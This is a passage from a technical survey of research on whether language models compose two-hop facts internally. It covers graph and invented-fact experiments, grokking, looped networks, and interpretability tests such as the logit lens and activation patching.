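The same three models did badly on a test that looks simpler. Detkov and colleagues generated random graphs of 50 to 60 nodes with an average of three connections per node. They gave each node a random two-letter label and listed the connections in the prompt as pairs such as AB-CD. The models had to name any node whose shortest path from a given start was two hops.

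A model can score some points by guessing. In a graph of 55 nodes, any two nodes are connected with probability p = 3/54. A randomly chosen node is exactly two hops from the start if it is not directly connected to the start but shares at least one neighbour with it. The probability of this is (1 − p)(1 − (1 − p²)⁵³), or about 14%. Extending the calculation by one hop gives roughly 25% for three hops.

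| Distance from the start | Models that name a node | Randomly chosen node |
|---|---|---|
| One hop | 99–100% | 6% |
| Two hops | 9–40% | 14% |
| Three hops | 12–24% | 25% |

The weakest model did no better than a random label at two hops, and no model beat a random label at three. Scores below chance could be explained by models naming a direct neighbour of the start, which is always wrong. When models were asked whether a given node was at a given distance, their accuracy fell from 93–100% at one hop to 49–56% at three, where guessing would score 50%. When asked to list every node at the right distance, they succeeded at most 12% of the time at two or more hops.

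The graph is harder than a chain of named relations because of several of its features, not because of the number of facts. A graph of this size has about 80 connections, more than the 34 facts in a two-hop Wikidata prompt but fewer than the 102 in a six-hop one.

- **A step has no single result.** Ann has one parent in the prompt, but a node has about three neighbours, each with neighbours of its own. Connection is not a function, so the model must choose a branch and keep to it.
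- **The connections have no direction.** In a sentence about Bruno's birthday, Bruno comes first and the date follows. In a list of pairs, a node's neighbours may stand on either side of it, and copying what follows a label misses about half of them.
- **The answer must meet a further condition.** The second step can lead back to the start or to one of its direct neighbours, and the model has to exclude those nodes.
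- **The labels all look alike.** A question about a director's birth year asks for a year, which rules out most of the text. Any of the 54 other labels could be the answer to a graph question.

The extra condition explains only part of the models' failure. A solver that followed a random connection from the start, then a random connection from there, would return to the start about 32% of the time and land on a direct neighbour about 4% of the time. Naming its endpoint would therefore give the right answer about 64% of the time. The models scored at most 40%, which suggests that they often failed to make two connected steps.

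### Why the studies disagree

Four tests of two-hop composition from the prompt have given results from chance to perfection.

| Test | Models | Wrong endings in the prompt | Two-hop result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu | Base models, up to 8 billion weights | 2 | 33–50%, where chance is 33% |
| Guo and colleagues | Base models, 7–8 billion weights | 1 | Near an even split between the two endings |
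| Detkov and colleagues | DeepSeek, Kimi, Nemotron | 16 | 100%, where chance is 6% |
| Greenblatt | Claude Opus 4.5 | The rest of each lookup table | 100%, with repeats |

The low scores came from the prompts with the fewest wrong endings, so extra decoys cannot explain them. The wording of the questions may explain some of the difference. Allen-Zhu's question names only the final attribute, so the model must infer that a same-year sentence supplies the missing link, while a Wikidata question such as the one about a film director's birth year names both relations. But Guo and colleagues' prompts state the relations clearly, and the models they tested still split the probability between the two endings.

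Model size is a more plausible explanation, though it seems to affect the number of chains a model can handle more than their length. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) gave models graphs in which several branches of equal length lead away from a start node. The model was given the last node of one branch and had to name that branch's first node without writing anything else. A network of 1.6 million weights, trained from scratch, learned to trace branches of up to three steps. GPT-4o reached five steps after further training on the task, and GPT-5.4 reached seven with solved examples in its prompt. The larger models handled many branches much better.

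A model reaches a depth here if it scores reliably above chance for at least one number of branches, so GPT-5.4 may still get many seven-step questions wrong. Even so, the pattern matches the Wikidata results, where large models always picked the right chain out of 17 at two hops but failed on long chains. When Xu and colleagues trained models to write out the path on the same task, the models solved twenty-step graphs after only 20 training updates.

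However, a model does not need to be large to have this skill. Guo and colleagues' three-layer network learned to compose two hops perfectly, so eight billion weights are more than enough. The small base models probably lack training that rewards following links, and larger models may have received such training in pretraining, later training or both.

Allen-Zhu doubts that later training can easily supply such a skill. In earlier experiments with small networks, training after pretraining tended to sharpen abilities that a model already had, and teaching a new one took about as long as pretraining itself. On this view, developers should mix retrieval and multi-hop examples into pretraining from early on. The fine-tuned Llama 2 is a partial counterexample, since 1,000 prompts were enough to stop it from guessing. But Guo and colleagues used the same kinds of chain for training and testing,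 so the model may have learned those sentence patterns and might still fail on differently worded facts. Comparing a base model with its instruction-trained version on identical prompts would directly test the effect of later training.

### Whether matching names is enough

Greenblatt's test requires little knowledge from outside the prompt. It uses the chains through numbers from the previous section, but gives Claude Opus 4.5 a table for each hop with every possible entry, such as the winner of the physics prize for each year. The rows that aren't needed serve as decoys. With the tables and the question repeated, the model scored 100% at two and three hops and a little over 75% at four. Repeating the tables probably helps for the same reason that repeating documents helps when they are in the wrong order.

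Greenblatt points out that the model can solve each hop by exact string matching. It finds the number 53 in a table, reads the name next to it, finds that name in the next table, and reads off the birthday. It doesn't need to understand prizes or birthdays. The same method would work on Ann's prompt with separate decoy families. Bruno's name appears twice, once as Ann's parent and once beside his birthday, so a model can reach 3 May by going from one mention of his name to the other, without using the words "parent" or "birthday". The three-layer network works this way, and its input contains no relation names.

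Even this is a real skill, since base models fail at it, but it requires much less than understanding what a question asks. Prompts in which each name occurs in several relations require more of a model, because the other mention of Bruno might be about his friend. The small world of Evelo and colleagues has this property, but their prompts let models write out steps. Detkov and colleagues used random graphs with repeated labels and allowed no written steps, and the models' performance fell almost to chance. But the graphs also lack relation names, which a model could use to choose the right mention.

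## Composing invented facts added by training

Stating invented facts in the prompt rules out help from pretraining, but it also leaves the model with nothing to recall from training. To test recall and combination together, researchers invent people, train a model on single facts about them, and then ask composed questions that were not in the training data. For example, a model might learn from one document that Ann's parent is Bruno and from another that Bruno's birthday is 3 May, and then be asked for the birthday of Ann's parent. Because the researchers invented Ann and wrote every sentence about her, they know that no pretraining text links her to that date, and they know which facts appeared together in training.

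### Fictional couples

Balesni and colleagues wrote 693 chains of facts about characters in an imaginary saga, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". They then fine-tuned four pretrained models (Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o). The training data contained the individual facts about every couple, each in 30 wordings. To teach the models to compose, it also contained composed questions about 450 of the couples, such as "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", answered both directly and step by step. The test used the composed questions about the other 243 couples.

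All four models learned the single facts, and they did well on the new composed questions when they could write out the steps. When they had to answer directly, they scored no better than chance. Accuracy would miss a slight increase in the right city's probability that didn't make it the top choice, so Balesni and colleagues also checked the probabilities for Llama and Qwen. Both models gave the right city about the same probability as a city taken from another couple's answer.

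Facts stored in the wrong layers can't be the whole explanation. If facts were stored at random depths, about half of the pairs would be in a usable order, and accuracy would be near 50%. Balesni and colleagues also forced the right order on Llama by teaching it the marriages while updating only its first dozen layers and the birthplaces while updating only the next dozen. They then trained all the layers on composed questions. Accuracy stayed at chance, even when they added a training objective that pushed layer 10 to represent the spouse. Llama learned to do this for the couples in its composed training questions, but not for the others.

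### One invented fact and one real one

The result changed when the model met the two facts in other ways.

| How the model met the two facts | Models tested | Composed questions answered directly |
|---|---|---|
| Both invented, in separate documents | All four | Chance |
| First invented, second learned in pretraining | Llama 3 8B | About 20% |
| Both invented, in the same training document | Llama 3 8B | Above chance |
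| Both invented, in the prompt with ten decoy couples | Llama 3 8B | Above chance |

For the second row, Balesni and colleagues taught Llama only first hops, such as "Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala". They then asked for the creator of Nadia's favorite language, Martin Odersky, whom Llama knew from pretraining. They did this with 17 small sets of facts and gave no composed examples. Llama recalled over 99% of the new facts and about 65% of the real ones, so a model that always combined the facts it knew would score about 64%. Llama's 20% is less than a third of that, but it is still strong evidence that Llama can compose, since only Scala connects Nadia to Odersky.

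The same-document result is weaker evidence. If Showing always follows Russ's name in a document, the model can link the two directly, without using Hay. Balesni and colleagues put other text between the two facts. A few sentences about the couple's heights and climbing trips did not lower accuracy. Facts about three other couples did, and facts about ten others reduced it to chance, though the model still gave the right city a higher probability than a random one. Even the result with three other couples doesn't establish composition, because a model that linked each name to all four cities in its document and then picked one would be right a quarter of the time.

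### A hundred thousand biographies

Balesni and colleagues added facts to pretrained models, and facts learned that late may behave differently from facts learned in pretraining. Karmim and colleagues avoided this problem by training networks from scratch on biographies of their 100,000 invented people. They wrote each biography in five wordings, with the attributes in a different order each time. The variety matters because Allen-Zhu found that a network trained on only one wording of each biography could memorise the biographies almost perfectly and still answer almost no questions about them.

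The networks correctly answered 97% of one-hop questions about people who had appeared only in plain biographies, but only 1% of two-hop questions such as "When was Zinedine's closest friend born?" The two-hop score was 1% for networks with 124 million, 354 million and 774 million weights.

Karmim and colleagues next added composed facts about one group of people to the pretraining text, in nine formats. Some formats were ordinary sentences and others were bare triples like those in databases. Some named the bridge entity (Zinedine's friend Thierry) and others left it out. The table shows five of the nine formats, and an answer about this group counts as correct if its first token is correct.

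| Text added about the group | Two hops, people in the group | Two hops, people outside | One hop, people outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single facts again, as triples | 8% | 1% | 97% |
| Composed sentences that name the bridge | 8% | 1% | 89% |
| Composed sentences without the bridge | 62% | 1% | 75% |
| Composed triples without the bridge | 79% | 1% | 40% |
| Composed sentences and triples, with and without the bridge | 83% | 1% | 83% |

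Examples that named the friend added nothing on their own, even though they showed both steps. A network that reads "Thierry" just before Thierry's birthday only has to learn a one-hop fact. Without the name, it has to get from Zinedine to the date by itself, as in the test.

The 83% may overstate how much the networks composed. Every person in the group had appeared in composed text during pretraining, so a network could have answered some questions by recalling a composed fact from that text. Karmim and colleagues conclude that the added text taught associations about particular people, not a rule the network could reuse. Accuracy for people outside the group also stayed at chance with the four formats not shown in the table.

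Because all friendships were within groups, the experiment can't show whether the network needed training on the step from Zinedine to Thierry or on the step from Thierry to his birthday.

### Which hop needs the practice

Zhang and colleagues studied the two hops separately. They trained a small eight-layer network on 40,000 facts about 2,000 made-up entities, written as symbols. They used 38,000 of these facts to build 273,600 composed training examples, while the other 2,000 appeared in training only on their own. They then tested the network on four kinds of new chains.

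| First fact | Second fact | New composed questions |
|---|---|---|
| Used in composed examples | Used in composed examples | Perfect, after long training |
| Seen only alone | Used in composed examples | Improves, later still |
| Used in composed examples | Seen only alone | Near chance |
| Seen only alone | Seen only alone | Near chance |

Only the second fact needs to have appeared in composed examples. *How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (2025) isolated this requirement by removing certain facts from the second position in every composed training example. The network then failed on questions that needed those facts second, even though they had appeared in other positions. The more often a fact had appeared in the second position, the sooner the network could use it there.

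Results differ on whether the first hop must also have appeared in composed questions. Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025), in *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, trained networks on invented people linked by relations such as mother and boss. They withheld seven different things from the composed training questions, including certain people, relations and person-relation pairs. Their networks could answer a new question only if both of its hops had appeared in the right positions in other composed questions, so they also failed when the first hop had been seen only on its own. The difference may come from size. Their networks had at most 15 million weights and were close to the limit of what they could store, while the network in the table had spare capacity and improved on such questions only late in training.

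### Why a known fact is in the wrong place

Zhang and colleagues trace the failure to what each part of the network has to do during training. For the single question about Bruno's birthday, the network reads both "Bruno" and "birthday" as input, so its lower layers can look up 3 May immediately. The upper layers only have to turn that result into an output word.

To answer the composed question, the lower layers use Ann and "parent" to find Bruno, and the upper layers must then combine Bruno with "birthday" to reach 3 May. The upper layers can do this for facts that appeared as second hops in training, but they never had to learn facts that the network saw only on their own.

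Two results support this account. For single questions, a simple linear map predicted the network's final activations from those at layer 5 almost perfectly, so the upper layers were doing little more than converting a finished answer. The map fitted much worse for composed questions. Zhang and colleagues also continued training only the upper layers on the facts the network had seen individually, giving them each fact as internal activations instead of words. Accuracy rose substantially on the two kinds of chain that had been failing, though the network saw no new composed examples.

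This helps explain why forcing the layer order didn't work for Llama. Balesni and colleagues did put the birthplaces in higher layers than the marriages, but they taught the birthplaces from text in which Hay's name was part of the input. They suspect that a model represents Hay differently as the answer to "Who is Russ married to?" than as the subject of "Where was Hay born?" If so, the upper layers must not only contain the second fact but also be able to retrieve it from the lower layers' representation of Hay.

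### Generalising long after memorising

The "long training" in the table above can continue far past the point where a network has learned its training examples. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, designed the symbolic task that Zhang and colleagues later adopted. Their network had learned over 99% of its training examples after about 14,000 steps, but up to then it had never answered more than 9.2% of new composed questions correctly. Accuracy on new questions approached 100% after about 50 times as many steps, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking. On chains made entirely of facts that had appeared in training only on their own, accuracy was still zero after two million steps.

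Wang and colleagues argue that a network changes its method, even when it already gets every training example right, because composing requires storing fewer facts. With the numbers above, a network that memorises everything has to store 40,000 single facts and 273,600 composed ones, or 313,600 in all. A network that composes needs the single facts in its lower layers and a second copy, in its upper layers, of those that serve as second hops, which makes at most 80,000. Training usually includes weight decay, a steady pressure towards smaller weights, which favours the solution that stores fewer facts. Stronger weight decay made the jump happen earlier.

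By the same reasoning, more composed examples per single fact should make the network less likely to memorise, and they did. With 18 composed examples per fact, the network reached 96.7% accuracy on new questions before it had finished fitting the training data. Enlarging the data set while keeping the ratio of composed examples to facts fixed made no difference.

Wang and colleagues also trained networks to identify the older of two people. These networks did generalise to facts that had appeared in training only on their own. The lower layers can retrieve both ages at the same time, so one copy of each fact is enough. Large models likewise do better at adding two recalled numbers than at chaining two lookups.

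Johnston and colleagues tested the idea of two copies by measuring storage. Earlier work had put a network's capacity for facts at about two bits per weight. If each of N people has R relations to other people, the three ways of answering two-hop questions need roughly this many bits:

- **Memorising every composed answer:** N × R² × log₂N
- **Storing each fact twice:** 2 × N × R × log₂N
- **Storing each fact once and reusing it:** N × R × log₂N

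For 100,000 people with 17 relations each, that comes to about 480 million, 56 million and 28 million bits. At two bits per weight, the networks would need 240 million, 28 million and 14 million weights.

Without written steps, the measured capacity fitted the two-copy formula best. When the networks wrote out the middle answer, one copy seemed to be enough, as expected if the second lookup starts again from the bottom layer. This evidence is indirect, and the baseline was inexact because Johnston and colleagues measured only about 1.6 bits per weight on single facts. They also trained small classifiers to read the middle answer from the networks' activations, but these did no better on networks that composed than on networks that had memorised.

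Some of the networks never made the switch. When each person had four relations instead of 17, and there were ten composed questions for every single-fact question, small networks used up their capacity memorising composed answers. To improve, they would first have had to get worse at those answers to make room for the single facts, which doesn't happen easily in training.

### Running the same layers twice

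A looped network, the design that press reports attribute to GPT-6 Astra, needs only one copy of each fact because its second pass can use the same stored facts as its first. Zhang and colleagues built a looped network with four layers that process the input and then their own output. Because the same layers receive both words and their own results, training also pushes the network to represent both in a similar way. The similarity between its internal representation of the bridge entity and its representation of the same entity as an input rose from about zero to 0.81, where 1 is identical.

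| First fact / second fact | GPT-2 style, symbols | Llama style, symbols | GPT-2 style, sentences | Llama style, sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composed / composed | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Alone / composed | 97% | 99% | 98% | 98% |
| Composed / alone | 97% | 83% | 79% | 74% |
| Alone / alone | 84% | 54% | 66% | 62% |

The remedy also works on sentences from Wikidata, not only on symbols. Wang and colleagues had already found that sharing layers let a network compose facts it had seen only separately, though this ability developed much more slowly than ordinary generalisation.

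The bottom row shows that looping doesn't solve the problem completely. *DiscoLoop* (2026) found the same weakness in a plain looped network. The network had computed the bridge entity before the second pass began but often failed to use it. Where the facts are stored can't explain this failure, since the second pass has access to all of them. The paper proposes making the intermediate result look more like an ordinary input word.

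Looping also changes how many hops a network can learn. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (Yao, Du and colleagues, 2025) found that, as the number of hops increases, standard networks need proportionally more layers and exponentially more training data. Starting with short chains reduced the data needed but didn't remove the growth. In *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026), a looped network took more than 1.3 million training steps to master chains of up to four hops, then needed few more to reach 19. A network trained on chains of up to 20 hops scored over 90% on 21-hop chains after as few as 50 more steps. Most of the training apparently goes into finding the rule, and extending it to longer chains takes little more.

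These networks do seem to reach their answers through the bridge entities. In *When Do Stored Facts Become Available in Looped Transformers?*, Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026) replaced the part of such networks' activations that represented one entity in a chain with the part that represented another. The later entities and the final answer changed to match. When they instead inserted the same entity from a chain that reached it through a different relation, the answer stayed the same in over 99.5% of cases.

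### A fix that creates a shortcut

A much smaller change can also make a standard network pass the test. Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, trained networks on single facts and one trivial example for each bridge entity, such as answering "Bruno" when given "Bruno". In the simplest setting, with one first relation and one second relation, the networks then answered nearly all the composed questions, though none had appeared in training. Without the extra examples, they failed.

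To find out why, Lin and colleagues analysed a simplified network that can't carry out steps in sequence. Each word in the question has its own list of scores for the possible answers, and the network adds the lists together.

1. Training on parent(Ann) raises Bruno's score in Ann's list.
2. Training on birthday(Bruno) raises the score of 3 May in Bruno's list.
3. The word "birthday" raises every date equally, so on the composed question only Ann's list can pick out a particular date. So far, nothing in it favours 3 May.
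4. The extra example raises Bruno's score in Bruno's own list. Ann's list and Bruno's list now both favour Bruno. Training tends to find solutions in which similar lists share their structure, so Ann's list also acquires the preference for 3 May.

Lin and colleagues proved that, with enough entities, this simplified network always gives the right answer with the extra examples and never does without them. But the network gets from Ann to 3 May without first finding Bruno. The trick should therefore fail when Ann has a parent, a friend and an enemy, because her list then favours three birthdays and adding lists gives no way to choose the right one. Accuracy did fall steadily as the number of first relations rose from one to nine, both in the simplified network and in standard ones. Stronger weight decay or smaller starting weights restored much of the lost accuracy. They also moved the network's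 representation of "Ann's parent" closer to its representation of Bruno, which looks more like real composition.

This weakens the control that invented facts provide. They rule out shortcuts that existed before the experiment, but training on single facts can create a new one, even when those facts never appear in the same document. Lin and colleagues found signs of this in large pretrained models after further training on single facts. They dropped the first relation from the question, in effect asking in which city a novel was born. For questions that the models had learned to answer, the author's birthplace had become a much more probable answer even to this broken version. A similar check is to ask for Ann's own birthday when the training text never gave it. A model that answers 3 May has probably linked Ann to the date directly.

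### How much carries over to ordinary pretraining

The small networks learned under conditions that no large model meets. By my calculation, Wang and colleagues' network went through its data about 23 times before memorising it and more than 1,000 times before generalising. It also saw 7.2 composed examples for each individual fact. Balesni and colleagues gave their models one composed example for every two individual facts and went through the data once, with each item in 30 wordings. They acknowledge that this may have put too little pressure on the models to compose. The models' failures therefore show that a modest amount of training on new facts doesn't make them composable, but not whether more training would.

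Nobody knows the ratio in ordinary pretraining text, and it surely differs from fact to fact. This variation could explain the partial success with Nadia. The model had seen her favourite language only as a standalone fact, while the link from Scala to its creator had probably appeared as the second step of many descriptions. This combination works in the four-way test. If this explanation is right, the model should fail in the reverse design, where it knows the first fact from pretraining and learns an invented second one.

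Karmim and colleagues defend their use of small networks by arguing that extra weights can't replace a missing training signal. Detkov and colleagues found that large models do compose many real facts, but those facts may have appeared in composed form in the training data. Scale and exposure to composed facts increase together in such models, so we can't tell from their scores which one explains the result.

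A network trained only on symbols may also fail because it can't copy, which every large model can do. Lin and colleagues found that a pretrained model can already repeat a word on request, a task that resembles the extra examples their own networks needed. But the models that Balesni and colleagues used had also been through ordinary pretraining and still couldn't combine two invented facts, so copying may be necessary but isn't enough.

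Facts learned in pretraining also differ from one another. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) distinguishes "active" facts, which support further inferences after additional training, from "inert" ones, which a model can recall but not build on. Facts that a simple linear readout could easily extract from the activations were more likely to be active, and this measure predicted the difference better than recall did. The study tested statistical guesses, not two-hop chains, so the result applies to composition only by analogy. It suggests that invented facts taught to a finished model may resemble the inert facts more than the well-known ones.

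A direct test would use a model whose pretraining text is public. Researchers could count how often each fact appears as the second step of a description, then check whether the model composes the frequent ones and fails to compose the rest. If the results from the small networks carry over, it will, even among facts that the model recalls equally well.

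## Whether the model works out the middle answer internally

A right answer to the question about Ann does not show that the model identified Bruno as a middle step, because it may have learned a direct link from Ann to 3 May. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers check whether any of the model's internal states represents Bruno and whether the answer depends on that state. A state is the list of numbers that the network holds for one token after one layer.

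### Reading a state as a word

At the end of a forward pass, the model multiplies the last layer's state by a fixed matrix, W, to get a score for every token it could write next. The logit lens applies the same matrix to the state from an earlier layer, h_ℓ:

scores after layer ℓ = W h_ℓ

The highest-scoring token at a given layer is the one the model would write if it stopped at that layer. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of a 12-layer model that reads "A B C A B". The lens may rank C among the top 20 tokens at layer 6, and C then rises to first by the last layer.

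Researchers often score a reading by reciprocal rank, which is 1 divided by the word's place in the list. Here are invented readings for Ann's question. (The lens reads one token at a time, so a tester looks for the first token of a name or date.)

| After layer | Place of "Bruno" | Reciprocal rank | Place of the date | Reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 400th | 0.0025 | 1,000th | 0.001 |
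| 16 | 1st | 1 | 50th | 0.02 |
| 28 | 20th | 0.05 | 1st | 1 |

The middle answer, Bruno, reaches its highest rank before the date does, as expected if the model composes. If Bruno never ranked high, the model might have gone straight from Ann to the date.

The lens reads the middle layers as if they stored information in the same format as the last layer. When they don't, a name can be present in the state and still rank low. The lens also provides only correlational evidence, because a word can rank high in a state that later layers don't use.

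### Swapping a state between prompts

Activation patching tests whether a model's answer depends on a particular internal state. As *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) describes it, the experimenter runs the model on two versions of an input, copies that state from the first run into the second, and checks whether the output changes.

Suppose a tester runs a model on "The birthday of Cleo's parent is", saves its internal state at the word "parent", and pastes that state into the same place in "The birthday of Ann's parent is". If the answer changes from 3 May to 9 October, the state carried something that the answer depends on. That could be the identity of Cleo's parent, Dario, but it could also be the date 9 October, because the model had already read "birthday" by that point.

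A better source for the state is a prompt with a different second relation, such as "The birthplace of Cleo's parent is", which doesn't require the model to work out a birthday. If the patched run still outputs 9 October, the state probably represented Dario, and the rest of the network looked up his birthday.

Another control replaces the network's representation of an entity with its representation of the same entity from a different context, which should leave the answer unchanged. Massoli and colleagues used this control on looped networks. Zhang and colleagues applied it to their small network during training, and the results fit the view that the network learns to compose as its representations of an entity become interchangeable.

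### Evidence for each hop

In a 2024 study, Yang and colleagues both read and altered the internal activations of LLaMA 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights. They tested the models on TwoHopFact, a new set of 45,595 two-hop prompts of 52 types.

For the first hop, they applied the logit lens to the state at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'" and recorded the probability of Stevie Wonder. They then changed the song to "Thriller", or changed the relation to "a plagiarist of 'Superstition'". If the model works out who the singer is, the probability of Stevie Wonder should be higher after the original phrase than after the altered one. At the best layer, this was true for 71% of prompts in the smallest model and 78% in the largest when the song changed, and for 63% and 76% when the relation changed. Chance is 50%. Changing the relation is the stricter test because the song title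 stays in the prompt, so a plain association between song and singer cannot explain the difference.

For the second hop, Yang and colleagues nudged the state in the direction that raised Stevie Wonder's probability, then checked whether the model's predictions moved closer to its predictions for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". This happened for 64% of prompts in the smallest model, 65% in the middle one and 61% in the largest, so size did not help. The test counts only the direction of the change, so a tiny improvement scores the same as a large one.

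When the song changed, the smallest model passed both tests on at most 46% of prompts, compared with 25% by chance. But if the two successes were unrelated, they would coincide on about 0.71 × 0.64 = 45% of prompts, so the overall figures give little sign that the two hops are connected. In the largest model, though, 12 of the 52 types of question passed both tests more than 64% of the time. Yang and colleagues regard their figures as a possible lower bound, because they examined one layer at a time and a model may spread the computation over several.

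### When the bridge arrives too late

*Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) looked for the layers where each hop happens. The researchers wrote 82,020 prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the middle answer is John Lennon and the final answer is Yoko Ono. They dropped a prompt if a model still answered correctly after they removed the starting entity ("Imagine") or the first relation ("the performer of"). They tested six models with 6.9 billion to 70 billion parameters.

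They read the states with a tool called Patchscopes, which pastes a state into a second prompt. This prompt lists names with short descriptions, such as "Syria: Syria is a country in the Middle East", and ends with a blank entry. The model then describes whatever the state represents, which can reveal a full name where the logit lens gives only one token.

Among correctly answered prompts, the bridge was readable at the end of "the performer of Imagine" in 46% to 75% of cases, depending on the model. The final answer was readable at the end of the prompt in 71% to 86%. The bridge appeared in earlier layers than the answer. In the 13-billion-weight LLaMA 2, which has 40 layers, the averages were layer 7.7 for the bridge and layer 16.9 for the answer.

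Biran and colleagues then examined prompts that a model got wrong although it knew both hops. The bridge was still readable in 41% to 78% of these cases. They suggest that the bridge often arrives after the layers that store the second fact, as also happens in small trained networks. The timing only partly supports this. In LLaMA 3 8B, the bridge appeared at layer 11.9 in failures and 8.9 in successes, but in two of the six models it appeared slightly earlier in failures.

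A direct test, called back-patching, takes a state from a later layer, inserts it at the same token in an earlier layer, and reruns the model from there. If the model worked out the middle answer too late, the answer can now pass through the layers that can use it. Back-patching corrected 32% to 66% of the failures, depending on the model and the token.

These percentages are upper limits. Biran and colleagues counted a failure as repaired if any choice of source and target layer produced the right answer, and a 32-layer model offers 496 choices for each token. Some repairs may be luck, especially where few answers are plausible. They note that the method is not practical unless someone can pick the layers in advance. Even so, a repair rate this high fits the idea that failures often come from too little depth, since back-patching adds no new information.

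*Bridge Routing Heads* (2026) later identified attention heads that carry the bridge entity through the network. Replacing the output of these heads with its average value raised the loss on two-hop questions by 0.84 to 2.07. If the loss is measured in natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability of the right answer fell to between 43% and 13% of its former value.

### Tasks with a middle word and tasks without one

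Khandelwal and Pavlick, whose accuracy results appear in the section on scoring, also looked inside the three-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. They kept only questions on which the model got every hop right, and their main analysis used only those it also composed correctly. Twelve of their 18 tasks had at least ten such questions. At every layer, they applied the logit lens to all tokens from the query to the end of the prompt and recorded the highest reciprocal rank of each intermediate value.

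The lens showed the middle answer in some tasks but not in others. When the model turned "bogus" into its Spanish opposite, "auténtico", the English word "authentic" appeared before the Spanish one. When it went from a film such as *Cape Fear* to its director's birth year, 1942, the lens showed no sign of Martin Scorsese before the year appeared. Even in two tasks of the same form, whether an intermediate number appeared depended on whether the model had to add 10 or 100 before doubling.

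Khandelwal and Pavlick call the first pattern compositional and the second direct. They scored each question by the highest reciprocal rank that an intermediate value reached at any layer. The score was below 0.1 or at least 0.5 for 82% of questions, and for 77% to 85% of questions in four other models.

The split comes partly from the scale. A score of at least 0.5 means first or second place, and a score below 0.1 means eleventh place or lower. Only third to tenth place, out of more than 100,000 tokens, fall in between. A director whose name came eleventh would count as absent, although a place that high is unlikely to be chance. The director's score also depends on the first token of the name, which may be a common first name like "Martin". Many antonyms, by contrast, are single words that the lens can read whole.

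The model sometimes answered wrongly even when its intermediate value was readable. Over all tasks combined, this value was easier to read when the answer was correct, but within individual tasks it was often just as easy to read when the answer was wrong. Khandelwal and Pavlick think the overall difference probably comes from the mix of tasks.

### One shift from question to answer

What decides the route? Khandelwal and Pavlick proposed that a model goes directly when the whole task amounts to one shift in its embedding space. An embedding is the list of numbers with which a token enters the network, and the matrix W holds a similar list for every token the model can write. Suppose that e(x) is the embedding of the question, averaged over its tokens, and u(y) is the list in W for the answer's first token. The task is a single shift if the same list of numbers, v, works for every question:

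e(x) + v ≈ u(y)

The best-fitting v is the average of u(y) − e(x) over a set of examples. Khandelwal and Pavlick computed it from 100 examples per task, then tested it on the remaining questions by measuring the angle between the predicted list and the true one.

Tasks that the shift fitted better showed weaker signs of an intermediate value. Differences in fit accounted for 65% of the variation in those signs between tasks (r² = 0.65). Whether the model went through an intermediate value was much less closely related to its accuracy (r² = 0.22), so it could answer well either way.

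Both figures come from only 12 tasks, and three of those differ only in the language of the translation, so there are fewer than 12 independent cases. A standard 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.9 for the first figure and from zero to about 0.7 for the second. The link with the shift also appeared in the four other models, at 0.61 to 0.75. The link with accuracy was also weak in three of them (0.08 to 0.14), but it was 0.45 in OLMo 2 with 13 billion weights.

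The kind of answer may explain some of the relationship between fit and route. Where a tokenizer splits years, directors born in the same decade share a first token, and the first tokens for other decades are similar. A shift that lands near the tokens for years will therefore fit well without identifying anyone's birth year. The fit for the second function alone, such as author to birth year, also predicted the route fairly well (r² = 0.51), but the fit for the first function did not (r² = 0.02).

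Khandelwal and Pavlick repeated the analysis with a version of Patchscopes that pastes each state into a prompt of repeated tokens and records which token the model would repeat next. The two tools gave broadly similar results for which tasks show a middle word, but the link with the shift fell to r² = 0.30. Khandelwal and Pavlick suggest that the logit lens reads a format better suited to intermediate values. Another possibility is that the first link was stronger because the logit lens and the measure of the shift both rely on the matrix W.

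### The patching check

Khandelwal and Pavlick then tested whether the middle word affected the answer. They paired tasks that share a first function, such as antonym then Spanish and antonym then German. They took one state from a German question, at the point where the middle word was most readable, and pasted it into a Spanish question. The table gives the average change in score for each of four possible answers. In its examples, the Spanish question starts from "bogus" and the German one from "philosophical".

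| Answer | Example | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite of the original word, in Spanish | auténtico | −0.95 |
| Opposite of the original word, in German | authentisch | −0.40 |
| Opposite of the other word, in Spanish | práctico | +0.20 |
| Opposite of the other word, in German | praktisch | +0.24 |

(The scores are presumably reciprocal ranks. They cannot be probabilities, because the two falls add up to more than 1.)

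The rise for "práctico" is the important result because neither question asked for that word. The pasted state must have carried "practical", which the rest of the network translated into Spanish. The effect is modest, though, since "práctico" gained only 0.20 even as the patch almost eliminated the original answer. The German answer gained slightly more, so the state also carried either the finished German word or the instruction to translate into German.

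The effects were smaller for the tasks that go from a product to its company and then to the company's chief executive or headquarters. Patching between the two arithmetic tasks mainly raised the other question's final answer, which suggests that the state held the result rather than the intermediate value. Patches had more effect on questions with a readable intermediate value than on those without one, so the lens readings reflect a real difference in how the model works.

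Films cannot be tested this way because only one task in the set, finding the director's birth year, starts by identifying a film's director. The only evidence that the model goes directly from film to year therefore comes from reading its internal states.

### When the answer appears before the bridge

In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) questioned whether longer chains follow the order that Biran and colleagues found. They applied Patchscopes to correctly answered MQuAKE questions of two to four hops. They compared the layer where the first bridge entity became readable, at the name that starts the chain, with the layer where the final answer became readable, at the end of the question.

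In the eight-billion-weight Llama 3, the final answer appeared before the middle answer in 37% of two-hop questions, 46% of three-hop questions and 70% of four-hop questions, counting only questions where both were readable. Liu and colleagues conclude that models do not simply resolve one hop after another in successive layers. They propose that the early layers recall many related facts at once, including facts from later hops, and that attention in deeper layers picks out the answer.

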